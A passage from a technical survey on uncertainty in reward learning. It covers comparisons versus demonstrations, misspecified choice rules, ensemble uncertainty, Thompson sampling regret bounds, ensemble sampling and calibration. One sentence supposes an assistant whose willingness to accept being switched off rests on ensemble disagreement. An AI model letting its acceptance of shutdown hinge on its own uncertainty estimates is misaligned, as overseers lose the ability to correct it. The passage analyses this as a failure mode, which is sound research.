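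Demonstrations by a noisily rational person determine the reward only up to potential shaping and changes that move reward between the possible results of one action while keeping their average. Comparisons can determine far more. If people compare every possible fragment of behaviour, including single moves and the empty fragment, and their errors follow the logistic rule exactly, the data fix the reward of every possible move. The errors help because their frequency depends on how much the rewards differ. A judge picks the better fragment 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1 and 95% of the time if it is higher by 3, whereas the choices of a judge who never errs show only which fragment is better.

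Most of the remaining ambiguity is harmless if the agent only has to find the best policy in the environment that produced the data, but it can do great harm in other environments. Suppose a robot learns from demonstrations in a place where a parcel carried across a yard arrives dry 90% of the time and wet 10% of the time. One reward function gives 1 for either result. Another gives 2 for a dry parcel and −8 for a wet one, which also averages 1. No demonstration there can distinguish the two, but in a rainier place where half the parcels get wet, crossing the yard is worth 1 under the first and −3 under the second.

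Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, for any values we choose for the agent's actions, some reward that fits the demonstrations produces them. Comparisons of fragments avoid the parcel problem, since people can judge a wet parcel against a dry one, but these comparisons don't constrain the reward for results that could never occur in training.

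### When the choice rule is wrong

People do not exactly follow the standard rules that inverse reinforcement learning assumes. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) ask how wrong a rule can be before it misleads an agent. They call a rule robust to an error if the agent still infers a reward equivalent to the true one, for example one that ranks all policies in the same order. Their central lemma shows that this holds exactly when people's real behaviour is what the assumed rule predicts for some equivalent reward.

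Given unlimited data, a wrong noise level passes this test. A person who makes fewer errors than the agent assumes behaves just like the assumed person with, say, all rewards doubled, and doubling rewards doesn't change their ranking. The skimming user fails the test, because their behaviour is what the rule predicts for someone with the opposite preference.

The definition also requires that the rule could have produced the observed behaviour, so in these cases the data contain no sign that the rule is wrong. For example, the skimming user's 73% fits the Bradley-Terry rule perfectly. A wrong choice rule is therefore harder to detect than the pump's missing cracked-pipe model, which caused a poor fit to the pressure readings.

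An agent can also be wrong about which options a person had. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan on this error, known as choice-set misspecification. Suppose a display fault always hides the best of three drafts. An assistant that assumes the user saw all three will conclude that the user dislikes the best one, and each further choice will strengthen that conclusion.

### One bit that more data cannot remove

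Even with no bias and no missing hypothesis, an agent's data may come from the wrong inputs. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) reduces this to a problem with two inputs. Each label at input 0 is a fair coin flip, while the label at input 1 always equals a hidden bit J, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. All the training data come from input 0, and the task is to predict the label at input 1.

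The agent tosses only the fair coin (input 0) and has to predict the other (input 1). Its uncertainty about the other coin is one bit, all of it epistemic. No number of labels from input 0 reduces this uncertainty, but a single label from input 1 removes it.

Researchers commonly define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data can remove, and measure it with the entropy formula. Young proves that no classification can satisfy both in every case. In this problem the formula counts the whole bit as epistemic, but the definition excludes it if "more data" means more of the same. Young accepts that "reducible" could mean reducible by some data or other, but points out that reducibility then depends on which data an agent can collect. Many systems in use don't account for this, such as those that respond to high epistemic uncertainty by sampling more from the usual source.

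A small overlap between the training data and the question reduces epistemic uncertainty slowly. Suppose the label at input 1 matches J 90% of the time, which leaves 0.37 nats of epistemic uncertainty. Ten labels from input 1 cut this to less than 0.007. But if only one training example in a million comes from input 1, at least a quarter of the original uncertainty remains until the dataset has about 780,000 examples.

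More data of the same kind can even increase epistemic uncertainty. In one of Young's experiments, two hypotheses agreed where there were data and differed elsewhere. As the number of data points rose from 2 to 32, the epistemic uncertainty about a point just outside the data rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats, because the data sharpened both hypotheses' predictions without favouring either.

As with the two coins, calibration tests don't detect this kind of ignorance. For a reward model, input 0 could be the kind of answer that people have compared, and input 1 a kind that appears only after reinforcement learning has changed the language model.

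### Disagreement that comes from the starting weights

An ideal ensemble would at least show this uncertainty, with half its members predicting 0 at input 1 and half predicting 1. Whether a real ensemble does so depends on what makes its members differ. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2021) splits the variance of a trained network's prediction into a part from random choices in training, such as the starting weights, and a part from which examples happened to be in the dataset. Members of a standard deep ensemble share one dataset, so their disagreement reflects only the randomness of training. If the dataset happens to contain too many impatient judges, every member learns to favour short answers.

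Young calculates the disagreement exactly for a linear model with more weights than data points and no noise in the labels. Ordinary gradient training adjusts the weights only in directions that the data constrain, and leaves the rest where they started. The variance of the ensemble's predictions at an input x is therefore:

ensemble variance = α² · ‖x_free‖²

Here α is the standard deviation of the starting weights, and x_free is the part of x that lies outside the directions covered by the training inputs. The exact Bayesian variance has the same form, with the prior's standard deviation τ in place of α. Whatever the data, the ensemble's standard deviation is ten times too small if α is 0.1 and τ is 1, and ten times too large if α is 10. Ensembles of 256 members, each with 60 weights and trained on 20 data points, matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%.

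Defenders of ensembles can reply that, by the same formula, the ensemble matches the posterior exactly when α equals τ. The random prior functions of Osband and colleagues (2018) extend this to noisy data by also perturbing each member's labels. Young accepts that such anchored ensembles sample the posterior, and directs the result at the usual ensembles, whose starting weights nobody chose as a prior. The guarantee for anchored ensembles covers only linear models with Gaussian noise.

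Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, study models closer to neural networks, in which only the last layer learns and the earlier features are random. When these networks have more features than data points, the average of infinitely many of them equals a single infinitely wide network. The variance between members therefore measures how much a typical member's prediction would change if it were replaced by that wider network.

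In the special case of Gaussian features, this variance is proportional to the posterior variance of a Gaussian process. Even then, its size depends on the network because it is divided by D − N − 1, where D is the number of features and N the number of data points. With six data points, increasing the number of features from 200 to 400 roughly halves the reported uncertainty, although the agent has no new data. With ReLU features, which are common in real networks, the variance and the Gaussian-process posterior differed considerably from one input to another.

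### Disagreement that vanishes

A second theorem by Young covers networks trained on many related problems instead of one dataset. Suppose each problem has its own hidden bit J, and training includes the labels at input 1. The best prediction before seeing any label from input 1 is then 50%, and training pushes every ensemble member towards it. Their disagreement falls to zero, but the uncertainty about J does not change.

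Young tested this on the version of the problem with 90% reliable labels, where the true epistemic uncertainty is 0.368 nats. The estimate from eight small networks was 0.231 nats after ten training steps and 0.00035 after 30,000, so it became less accurate as the networks learned the task.

Something similar could happen to a reward model trained on comparisons from thousands of users. If half of them want brevity, half want detail, and nothing in the prompt reveals which, every ensemble member will learn to predict a 50% chance that the user prefers the shorter response. Asking the current user one question would settle what they want. But because the members agree, an assistant that used their disagreement to decide whether to ask, or whether to accept being switched off, would have no reason to do either.

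Scale may have the same effect. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proves that if each member of an ensemble is itself the average of many networks, the members disagree less as each one averages more networks, and in the limit they don't disagree at all. Kirsch also took 24 image classifiers trained on photographs of animals and vehicles and sorted them into groups, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. The larger the groups, the less they disagreed about pictures of house numbers, which were absent from the training data, and the worse this disagreement was at separating unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones.

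Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network internally acts as such an average. In ensembles of ten small digit classifiers, widening the networks reduced disagreement on both familiar and unfamiliar images, with little change in accuracy. Kirsch then extracted ten different sub-networks from a single wide network, and these disagreed about as much as ten separately trained wide networks. This is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't prove it. Wider networks were also slightly better at separating unfamiliar images from digits, so uncertainties can shrink while keeping their order. Even then, a pessimistic agent that subtracts a fixed multiple of the disagreement from the reward would be less cautious with a larger model.

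### Networks that state their own uncertainty

Some networks estimate their uncertainty without an ensemble. For a coin flip, such a network outputs a distribution over possible probabilities of heads instead of a single probability, and training scores this distribution against the observed outcome. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, prove that common losses don't favor distributions that accurately represent the network's uncertainty.

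Suppose a coin has landed heads once and tails once, and a network outputs a distribution over the coin's chance of heads. A common loss averages the log loss over that distribution. A uniform distribution from 0 to 1 gives a loss of 1 nat per toss, while putting all the probability on 50% gives 0.69. Training therefore favors complete certainty after two tosses, whereas Bayes' rule with a uniform prior would leave a standard deviation of 0.22. Training favors complete certainty after any number of tosses and under any convex loss, including log loss and squared error.

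The usual fix adds a penalty, with strength λ, for moving away from the even distribution. The proofs show that the learner stays certain if λ is too small and never becomes certain if λ is too large. They don't cover a range of values in between, though Bengs and colleagues expect that sharper bounds would narrow it. In their simulation with ten tosses of a fair coin, the designer could get almost any level of uncertainty by choosing λ. The lowest-loss distribution had an entropy of 0 bits at λ = 0.00001, about 7.4 bits at λ = 0.1 and 9.96 bits at λ = 10, out of a maximum of 9.97.

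A single toss can't show whether a wide distribution was appropriate, because that depends on how much data the learner already had. Bayes' rule accounts for this by applying one prior to the whole dataset, while these losses apply a prior to every example. The result therefore doesn't cover ensembles or the Bayesian linear head, and it applies to a reward model only if the designers trained it to output such a distribution.

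### Learning from pairs of answers

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, change the data instead of the loss. They collect two independent answers to each question and train a network to predict both, letting it use the first answer when it predicts the second. A network that already knows how likely each answer is gains nothing from the first one. If the first answer changes its prediction of the second, something was missing from its knowledge. The size of the change gives an estimate of the epistemic variance:

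V = P(y) · (P(y again | y) − P(y))

For the fair coin, seeing heads leaves the prediction at 50%, so V = 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. For the coin that always lands the same way, seeing heads raises the prediction to 100%, so V = 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, which is correct because that coin's true chance of heads is either 0 or 1.

Johnson and colleagues prove that if the network's predictions of pairs are calibrated, V equals the average squared gap between its single predictions and the true probabilities. The proof does not assume that the truth lies among the network's hypotheses. With only two possible answers, a separate set of paired answers can also correct an imperfectly calibrated network. These guarantees hold on average over questions from the same source as the test data, not for each question individually.

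They tested the method on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people, so the true share of people choosing each label was approximately known. A harder version of the test added extra labels and scrambled the middle of each picture. For each method, the table compares the network's estimate of its squared error with the actual squared error.

| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated, harder task | Actual, harder task |
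|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 8 networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Pair prediction | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction with a distance-aware network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's actual error almost tripled on the harder task, but its estimate didn't change. Pair prediction tracked the increase.

In another test, a network imitated experts who crossed a frozen lake and always knew which patch was unsafe. The network's input showed the patch only half the time. When it didn't, a filter based on pair prediction rejected the routes across the lake and kept those around it. The network could learn that it lacked information the experts had because the two demonstrations in each training pair shared the same unsafe patch.

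### Which assumptions reward models meet

The proof that comparisons can determine a reward assumes that people's choices follow the logistic rule exactly and that the choice probabilities are known exactly for every possible pair of fragments. Reward models assume the logistic rule, but people violate it through slips, biases and circular preferences. A preference dataset also usually holds only one judgement for each pair of answers it includes, and the reward model has to generalise to the other pairs.

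Small linear heads on a frozen language model come closest to the conditions under which an ensemble samples a posterior, because their output is linear in the trained weights. They still don't meet all of them, because human choices are not measurements with Gaussian noise, and heads that all train on the same comparisons have no perturbed data. *RewardUQ*'s penalty keeps each head near its starting weights, so in directions that the comparisons don't cover, the reported uncertainty is largely the spread of those starting weights, as in Young's linear model. That uncertainty is correct only if the designers chose the spread as a sensible prior. The linear proofs don't apply to ensembles of adapters, which change the language model itself.

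Pair prediction requires two independent judgements of the same two answers, which developers could collect from two people or from one person judging twice. If two people judge, differences in taste between people count as chance, and the network's remaining uncertainty is about the answers. If one person judges twice, that person's taste counts as something the network could learn, but the second judgement may not be independent because the person may remember the first.

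Neither choice covers the answers that a language model starts to produce after reinforcement learning, unless developers collect new pairs for them. A second judgement also doesn't correct a bias that all the judges share. If all the judges skim, the second will tend to pick the short draft too, and the network will be justifiably confident that judges prefer it, even though the other draft is better.

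## Proofs about Thompson sampling with an inexact posterior

An agent that chooses its own data can fill some of these gaps. In Young's problem, a single label from the unseen input would settle the question, and an agent that explores would collect it. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, makes an agent explore in proportion to its uncertainty. The proofs about it concern how much the agent loses while it learns, and how much more it loses when its posterior is approximate.

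### Bandits and regret

Theorists usually study exploration in a bandit problem, named after the slot machine. An agent has K actions, called arms, and each has a fixed average reward that the agent doesn't know. At every step the agent picks one arm and receives a random reward from it, without seeing what the others would have paid. Regret is the reward it loses compared with always picking the best arm:

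Regret(T) = T · m* − Σ m(arm chosen at step t)

Here T is the number of steps, m is an arm's average reward and m* is the highest average. If two arms have average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 and the agent picks the worse one 300 times in 1,000 steps, its regret is 30. An agent that gradually stops picking worse arms has sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than T, so its average loss per step tends to zero. An agent with linear regret keeps losing reward at a constant rate.

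Frequentist regret is the loss for one fixed set of true average rewards. Bayesian regret is that loss averaged over sets drawn from the agent's prior, so a bound on it relies on the prior being correct.

At each step, Thompson sampling draws one hypothesis from the posterior, picks the arm that would be best if that hypothesis were true, and uses the observed reward to update the posterior.

A Thompson sampling agent picks each arm with probability equal to the posterior probability that the arm is best. The writing assistant that put the probability that a short draft is best at two thirds would therefore offer a short draft two thirds of the time.

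### The bound for exact posteriors

The proof in *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) shows why this works. It splits the expected regret of one step into two differences:

regret = (true value of the truly best arm − sampled value of the chosen arm) + (sampled value of the chosen arm − its true value)

In each round, the regret of Thompson sampling is the sum of two differences. The first is the true value of the best action minus the value the sampled hypothesis gives the chosen action, and the second is the amount by which the sample overrates the chosen action. With an exact posterior, the truth and the sampled hypothesis have the same distribution given the data so far, so the first difference is zero on average. Choosing the action produces data that correct the second. With an approximate posterior, the first difference no longer averages to zero. *Kernel-based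 guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* (2026) points out that the designer must then also control the error at the best action, which the agent may never have tried.

Russo and Van Roy (2016), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, turned this property into a general bound on Bayesian regret:

Regret(T) ≤ √(Γ · H(A*) · T)

H(A*) is the entropy of the prior's distribution over which arm is best. Γ is an upper limit on the information ratio, which is the square of a step's expected regret divided by the information the step provides about the best arm. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes this ratio as roughly the cost per bit. A step that provides I units of information can therefore have an expected regret of at most √(Γ · I). All the steps together can provide at most H(A*) units of information,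 and the sum of their regret limits is largest when that information arrives evenly over the T steps.

In a linear bandit, an arm's average reward is a weighted sum of d known features, with weights the agent has to learn. Suppose there are ten features and 1,024 arms, each equally likely to be the best. If the noise variance and the largest prior variance of an arm's value are both 1, then Γ is at most 40 and the entropy H(A*) is 6.93 nats. The regret bound is about 1,700 over 10,000 steps and 17,000 over a million, so the bound on average regret per step falls from 0.17 to 0.017. If the prior instead gave one arm a 99% chance of being best and split the rest evenly, the entropy would be 0.125 nats and the bound over 10,000 steps would be about 220.

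Entropy grows with the number of arms, which makes the bound useless for very large sets of arms. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) replaces entropy with the information needed to learn the truth approximately, which is enough when similar arms give similar rewards.

In *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, Bubeck and Liu (2013) proved that, with K arms and rewards between 0 and 1, Thompson sampling's Bayesian regret over T rounds is at most 14√(TK) for every prior. They also found a prior for which no algorithm can get below √(TK)/20, so only the constant in the bound could improve. The bound still assumes that the true reward distributions are drawn from the same prior that the agent uses.

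### Wrong priors

*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) bounds the cost of using a wrong prior instead of the right one:

loss in total reward ≤ 2T² · TV · B

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event, and B is the largest possible gap between arms. Since no agent can lose more than T · B, the bound is informative only if TV is below 1/(2T). Over 10,000 steps, this means the two priors must differ by less than 0.005 percentage points on every event.

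Some wrong priors do as much harm as this suggests. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) gives a counterexample in which safe arms succeed half the time and a risky arm may succeed three quarters of the time. The agent's prior gives this higher rate a probability of only 1/T², where T is the number of steps. With one risky arm and 1,000 steps, that is one in a million. Trying the safe arms reveals nothing about the risky one, so the probability does not change, and the chance that the agent ever tries the risky arm is at most one in 1,000. If the risky arm is better, the agent almost always misses about 250 successes.

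For two arms and two hypotheses, *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (2015) gives a regret bound of order √(T/p), where p is the prior probability of the true hypothesis. Cutting p from 25% to 1% makes the bound five times as large. At p = 1/T² the bound exceeds T, so it gives no useful guarantee in cases like the risky arm.

*Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) explains that standard frequentist proofs avoid the problem by assuming a diffuse prior, which ensures that the agent tries every arm enough. In *On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms*, Mazumdar, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020) derived a regret bound for fixed true values that depends on B, the prior's highest density divided by its density at the true value. The bound grows with √B · log B for the best arm but only with log B for the others. At B = 100, these factors are 46 and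 4.6. A misplaced prior does more harm on the best arm because an agent that underrates a good arm stops collecting the data that would correct the mistake.

### A small error that never shrinks

Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, study an agent that cannot compute the exact posterior, as is the case with neural networks. At every step, the agent instead samples from an approximation within a fixed distance ε of the posterior. They prove that this does not guarantee sublinear regret, however small ε is. They measure distance by the α-divergence, a family that includes KL(posterior ‖ approximation) at α = 1 and KL(approximation ‖ posterior) in the limit as α approaches 0.

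For positive α, their counterexample moves a little probability from the hypotheses that rank the arms correctly to the rest. Suppose the approximation divides the first group's probability by e^0.01. KL(posterior ‖ approximation) is then at most 0.01 nats, but the agent picks the worse arm at least about 1% of the time, even when the posterior puts all its probability on the correct ranking. If the arms' mean rewards differ by 0.1, the agent loses at least about 1,000 in expected reward over a million steps and 10,000 over ten million.

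Below α = 1, the approximation can instead drop every hypothesis under which the better arm is better. Suppose the prior gives the worse arm a 99% chance of being better. Dropping the other 1% creates a KL(approximation ‖ posterior) of only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, but the agent then always picks the worse arm. The proof assumes that an arm's rewards carry no information about how far the other arm is ahead or behind, so the posterior stays at 99% and the error at 0.01. The agent loses 100,000 in reward over a million steps.

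In both cases Phan and colleagues chose the approximation to cause high regret. They claim only that a small constant error isn't enough to guarantee low regret, not that low regret is impossible with a constant error.

Their simulations show the same two faults in a milder form. Two arms had mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, but the prior wrongly favoured the second, giving them means of 0.1 and 0.9. One approximation's standard deviations were 4.5 times the correct size, and another's were 0.3 times. Both had higher regret than exact Thompson sampling over 100 steps, averaged across 1,000 runs. The wide approximation kept trying the worse arm, while the narrow one committed to it.

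Forced exploration can repair the second fault. At step t, the agent picks an arm at random with a probability, such as 1/t, that shrinks towards zero but sums to infinity over all steps. With 1/t, this adds only about 14 random picks over the first million steps, but they continue forever, so the posterior eventually concentrates on the best arm.

Whether a bounded error then forces the approximation to follow depends on its direction. Suppose the error is as large as 1 nat:

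| Posterior probability of the worse arm | Most that KL(approximation ‖ posterior) ≤ 1 allows | Most that KL(posterior ‖ approximation) ≤ 1 allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−10 | about 5% | about 63% |
| 10^−100 | under 0.5% | about 63% |

Phan and colleagues proved that forced exploration restores sublinear regret for α ≤ 0, even with a large constant error, but cannot do so for positive α. Variational inference falls under α ≤ 0 because it minimises KL(approximation ‖ posterior). In a simulation with 50 arms and 3,000 steps, forced exploration reduced the regret of both variational inference and a five-member ensemble, but did not help an approximation that was too wide.

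### Errors that shrink

Mazumdar and colleagues let the approximation improve as data arrive. In their example, two arms pay 1 and 0 on average. The approximate posterior for the worse arm is correct except that it gives a small probability to a value of 2, and the agent picks the worse arm whenever it draws this value. If that probability stayed at 1%, the agent would lose 10,000 in reward over a million steps. If the probability at step t were 1/√t, the agent would lose about 2,000, and if it were 1/t, about 14.

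They state the result in terms of n, the number of times the agent has tried the worse arm. If the error is n^−α, where α is now just a rate, regret is at least of order T^(1−α). Logarithmic regret, the best possible in this setting, therefore requires the error to fall at least as fast as 1/n.

Langevin sampling, which adds noise to ordinary gradient training, can meet the requirement. Mazumdar and colleagues start each round from the previous round's sample, so a fixed number of steps is enough. They shrink the step size as data accumulate, because a more concentrated posterior needs a more accurate sample. With small batches of data, the computation per round doesn't grow, and the agent still achieves logarithmic regret.

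The proof requires the logarithm of the posterior to be a concave function of the parameters, so the posterior can have only one peak, whereas a neural network's posterior has many. *Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective* (2025) lists later regret bounds for other approximate samplers, including variational inference and Metropolis-Hastings, which accepts or rejects proposed moves as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo does.

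These proofs also make the agent less certain than Bayes' rule implies. Mazumdar and colleagues multiply the posterior's variance by 8dκ³, where d is now the number of parameters per arm and κ, which is at least 1, measures how unevenly curved the problem is. Even in the simplest case, d = κ = 1, the standard deviation is 2.8 times the correct one. The extra variance gives the agent a reasonable chance of drawing an optimistic value for the best arm even when early bad luck has made that arm look poor. Average-case proofs don't need it because they average over good and bad luck. A perfectly calibrated posterior is therefore the right target for Bayesian regret, but proofs for a fixed truth often assume a wider one.

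For Bayesian regret in linear bandits, Qin, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling*, bound the loss of any agent, whatever method it uses:

Regret(T) ≤ bound for the exact posterior + η · Σ (distance at step t)

The distance compares the agent's probability of picking each arm with the posterior probability that this arm is best, and η depends on the scale of the rewards. A constant distance adds a term proportional to T to the regret bound. A distance that falls as 1/√t adds about 2η√T, which grows no faster than the bound for an exact posterior. The agent's other beliefs can be wrong, as long as it picks each arm with nearly the right probability.

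In *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Menet, Terzić and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a language model so that its chance of generating each candidate approaches the probability that the candidate is the best one. This avoids searching through a very large set, such as all proteins of a certain length. Their regret bound also adds up the gaps between the model and these target probabilities at each step, so a constant gap could again produce linear regret. The uncertainty about the rewards comes from a Gaussian process rather than the language model, and the theorem assumes that this process is correct.

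### Ensemble sampling in a two-armed case

*Ensemble Sampling* (Lu and Van Roy, 2017) replaces the posterior with M models drawn from the prior. At every step the agent picks one at random and acts as if it were true. It then updates all the models on the observed reward, adding separate noise for each, much as in the ensembles with random priors described earlier. In both methods, linear-Gaussian models are exact posterior samples only if the actions are fixed in advance. In ensemble sampling, the agent uses the models to choose its actions, so the data depend on the models' initial errors.

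Suppose the agent knows that one arm pays 0. The other pays 0.1, but the agent's prior for it is centred on 0, so each member starts with a 50% chance of valuing it below 0. If all M members do, every one of them prefers the known arm. The agent never tries the other arm, the members never receive any data about it, and the loss is 0.1 per step forever. This happens with probability 2^−M:

| Members | Chance that the agent never tries the better arm | Expected regret from this event over a million steps |
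|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | about 98 |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | about 0.1 |

Exact Thompson sampling doesn't get stuck in this way. It draws a fresh sample at every step, rather than reusing an initial set as an ensemble does, so it has another 50% chance of trying the arm each time.

To keep the expected regret from this event below 1, the ensemble needs 17 members for a million steps and 27 for a billion, so the required size grows only with the logarithm of T. This regret is very uneven across agents. With ten members and a million steps, on average one agent in 1,024 has a regret of 100,000 from this event, and the others have none.

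The calculation also assumes that the members start independently. If ten members formed two independent groups, and the members within each group always agreed, the chance of never trying the better arm would be 1 in 4 and the expected regret 25,000. An ensemble whose networks share a pretrained language model or converge to the same predictions, as in Young's second theorem, may have far fewer independent predictions than members.

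### How many members a linear bandit needs

Lu and Van Roy stated that an ensemble loses at most a fraction ε of the gap between the best and worst arms per step, beyond what Thompson sampling loses, if it has

M ≥ (4K/ε²) · log(4KT/ε³)

members. M grows only logarithmically with T, but for ten arms, 10,000 steps and ε = 0.1 it is already about 79,000. The proof also contains a mistake. Qin and colleagues noticed that its last step compares the ensemble with the arms that Thompson sampling would pick given the ensemble's history. Thompson sampling running on its own would have produced a different history. They add that the ensemble example in Phan and colleagues' work inherits this flaw.

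Qin and colleagues used their general bound to give the first rigorous analysis of ensemble sampling. The ensemble needs about KT/d members, ignoring logarithmic factors, for its regret to grow at the same rate as Thompson sampling's. With 100 arms (K), 10,000 steps (T) and ten features (d), that is 100,000 members, or ten per decision. Thompson sampling needs only one fresh sample per decision, so an ensemble this large defeats its purpose.

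Janz, Litvak and Szepesvári (2023), in *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits*, removed the dependence on the number of arms and proved that about d log T members are enough. Their proof requires only that at least one member be optimistic at every step, meaning that its highest predicted reward is at least the best arm's true mean reward. The ensemble need not resemble the posterior closely. With M members, the proof therefore guarantees only a chance of order 1/M that the agent picks an optimistic one, and the regret bound was of order d^2.5 · √T, worse than Thompson sampling's by a factor of d.

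*Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári, February 2026) closed this gap. With about d log T members, regret is of order d^1.5 · √T up to logarithmic factors, which matches Thompson sampling. The main difficulty is that each member's past noise affects which arms the agent picks, and those arms determine how later noise enters each member. Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári showed that, in any one direction, the members' accumulated noise behaves exactly like independent continuous-time random walks observed at times that depend on the agent's choices. They used this to prove that, with high probability, at least a constant fraction of the members stays optimistic throughout, which removes the extra factor of d.

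They also proved that a small ensemble can fail in many dimensions, as it can with two arms. If the agent can choose any arm within a sphere in d-dimensional space and its ensemble has at most d/2 members, then for some true reward, with probability at least one half, it loses at least a quarter of a point per step forever. Each member starts as one direction in the space, and the agent only ever tries arms within the span of these directions. It therefore never learns about the part of the true reward outside that span, which may account for half or more of the reward's squared length.

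For a linear reward model on 4,096 features of a frozen language model, an ensemble would need more than 2,048 members to avoid this result, whereas a standard deep ensemble has five. This is a worst case. A much smaller ensemble could do well if people's preferences depend on only a few directions and the members happen to cover them.

*Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (Hwang and Oh, September 2026) reduced the sufficient ensemble size to about d log d + d log log T. The agent redraws the members' noise whenever the data have grown substantially in some direction, for example by doubling, so the proof only has to control the ensemble between two redraws instead of over the whole run. With 30 features, 10,000 steps and the theorem's settings, the agent redraws the noise at most 71 times.

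| Analysis | Sufficient members | Regret, up to logarithmic factors |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and Van Roy, 2017 | K log(KT), with a flawed proof | Thompson sampling's, plus a small loss per step |
| Qin and colleagues, 2022 | KT/d | √(dT), averaged over the prior |
| Janz and colleagues, 2023 | d log T | d^2.5 · √T |
| Janz and colleagues, 2026 | d log T | d^1.5 · √T |
| Hwang and Oh, 2026 | d log d + d log log T | d^1.5 · √T |

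These formulas omit constants, which can be very large. The February 2026 theorem requires at least 2000 · d · log(T/δ) members, where δ sets the allowed chance of failure. With 30 features, 10,000 steps and δ = 1/10,000, that is about 1.1 million. Hwang and Oh's experiment dropped the constants and used 553 members for this older method and 178 for their own. The two had similar regret, and the smaller ensemble reduced the running time from 0.259 to 0.180 seconds. The theory shows how the necessary size grows, but an engineer still has to find the actual number by experiment.

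Linear bandits also don't need an ensemble, because exact Thompson sampling has a simple formula there. Janz and colleagues describe the linear case as a testing ground for methods that people use where no such formula exists.

### Rewards outside the model class

The proofs so far assume that some hypothesis in the agent's list is true. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) works out what Thompson sampling does when no hypothesis in the list is true. Its example is a firm that has two models of demand and chooses between a high and a low price.

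Suppose one model predicts profits of 3 at the high price and 1 at the low price, and the other predicts 1 and 2. The high price actually earns 3 and the low price earns 4. Chance in the early results determines which model the firm becomes certain of. If those results lead it to charge the high price, it earns exactly what the first model predicts, becomes certain of that model and earns 1 less per period than it could, forever. If they favour the low price, it earns 4, which is closer to the second model's prediction of 2 than to the first model's 1, so it becomes certain of the second model and charges the best price.

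Now suppose the high price earns 1.5 and the low price earns 1. When the firm charges the high price, the results favour the second model, under which the low price is better. The firm then switches to the low price, but the results now favour the first model, under which the high price is better, so it switches back. It alternates forever, however much data it collects, and loses 0.5 each time it charges the low price.

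In both outcomes, the agent has linear regret even though its Bayesian updating is exact. It does well if one model fits better at both prices and recommends the right price. Dai and colleagues expect that with many models, under mild symmetry assumptions, the agent will usually settle on one or a few instead of wandering among them all.

### Irreversible harm and deep networks

Regret is a sum of losses, calculated as if the agent could always try again. Suppose the agent that runs the water pump uses Thompson sampling and the pipe is cracked. High pressure is best under the sound-pipe and worn-pipe models, which hold 95% of the weight, so the agent raises the pressure on the first step with probability 95%. The chance of a burst on that step is 57%. Each attempt adds only 0.14 to the regret, because normal pressure earns 0.5 and high pressure earns 0.36 on average, and the calculation assumes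 that the pump works again at the next step.

Forced exploration makes this worse because it sometimes picks an arm at random, however dangerous that arm is under the posterior. But a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps the pressure normal. A low-regret guarantee therefore doesn't support using Thompson sampling where one mistake can be irreversible, even if the posterior is exact.

The ensemble results don't cover deep networks either. Qin and colleagues' bound extends to Gaussian processes when there are finitely many arms, and they note that very wide networks train almost like Gaussian processes under suitable conditions. But they add that extending the proof to networks would take significant technical work. Hwang and Oh leave nonlinear rewards to future research, and none of these analyses gives a sufficient number of members for an ensemble of deep networks.

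## Tests of calibration on held-out images and text

The proofs about Thompson sampling don't cover deep networks, so researchers have to measure how good the networks' uncertainty estimates are. They usually test calibration on held-out examples, which the network didn't see in training.

### Overconfidence

Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that modern networks tend to be overconfident, meaning they are right less often than their probabilities imply. A classifier calculates a score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling, the standard fix, first divides every score by one number, T, chosen to make the correct answers in a held-out set as probable as possible. Suppose a network choosing between "cat" and "dog" scores "cat" 3 higher, which gives it a 95% probability. With T = 1.5, the difference shrinks to 2 and the probability to 88%. The order of the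 classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, traced how overconfidence develops during training. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its calibration error was lowest after about 60 passes through the data and had risen by the 200th, while accuracy improved only a little. Early on, the network was much less confident about some pictures than others, but by the end it was almost as confident about the doubtful ones. They saw the same rise in calibration error when they fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a language model, on multiple-choice questions. The usual training loss encourages overconfidence because it always falls when the network gives more probability to the recorded label, however doubtful the example is.

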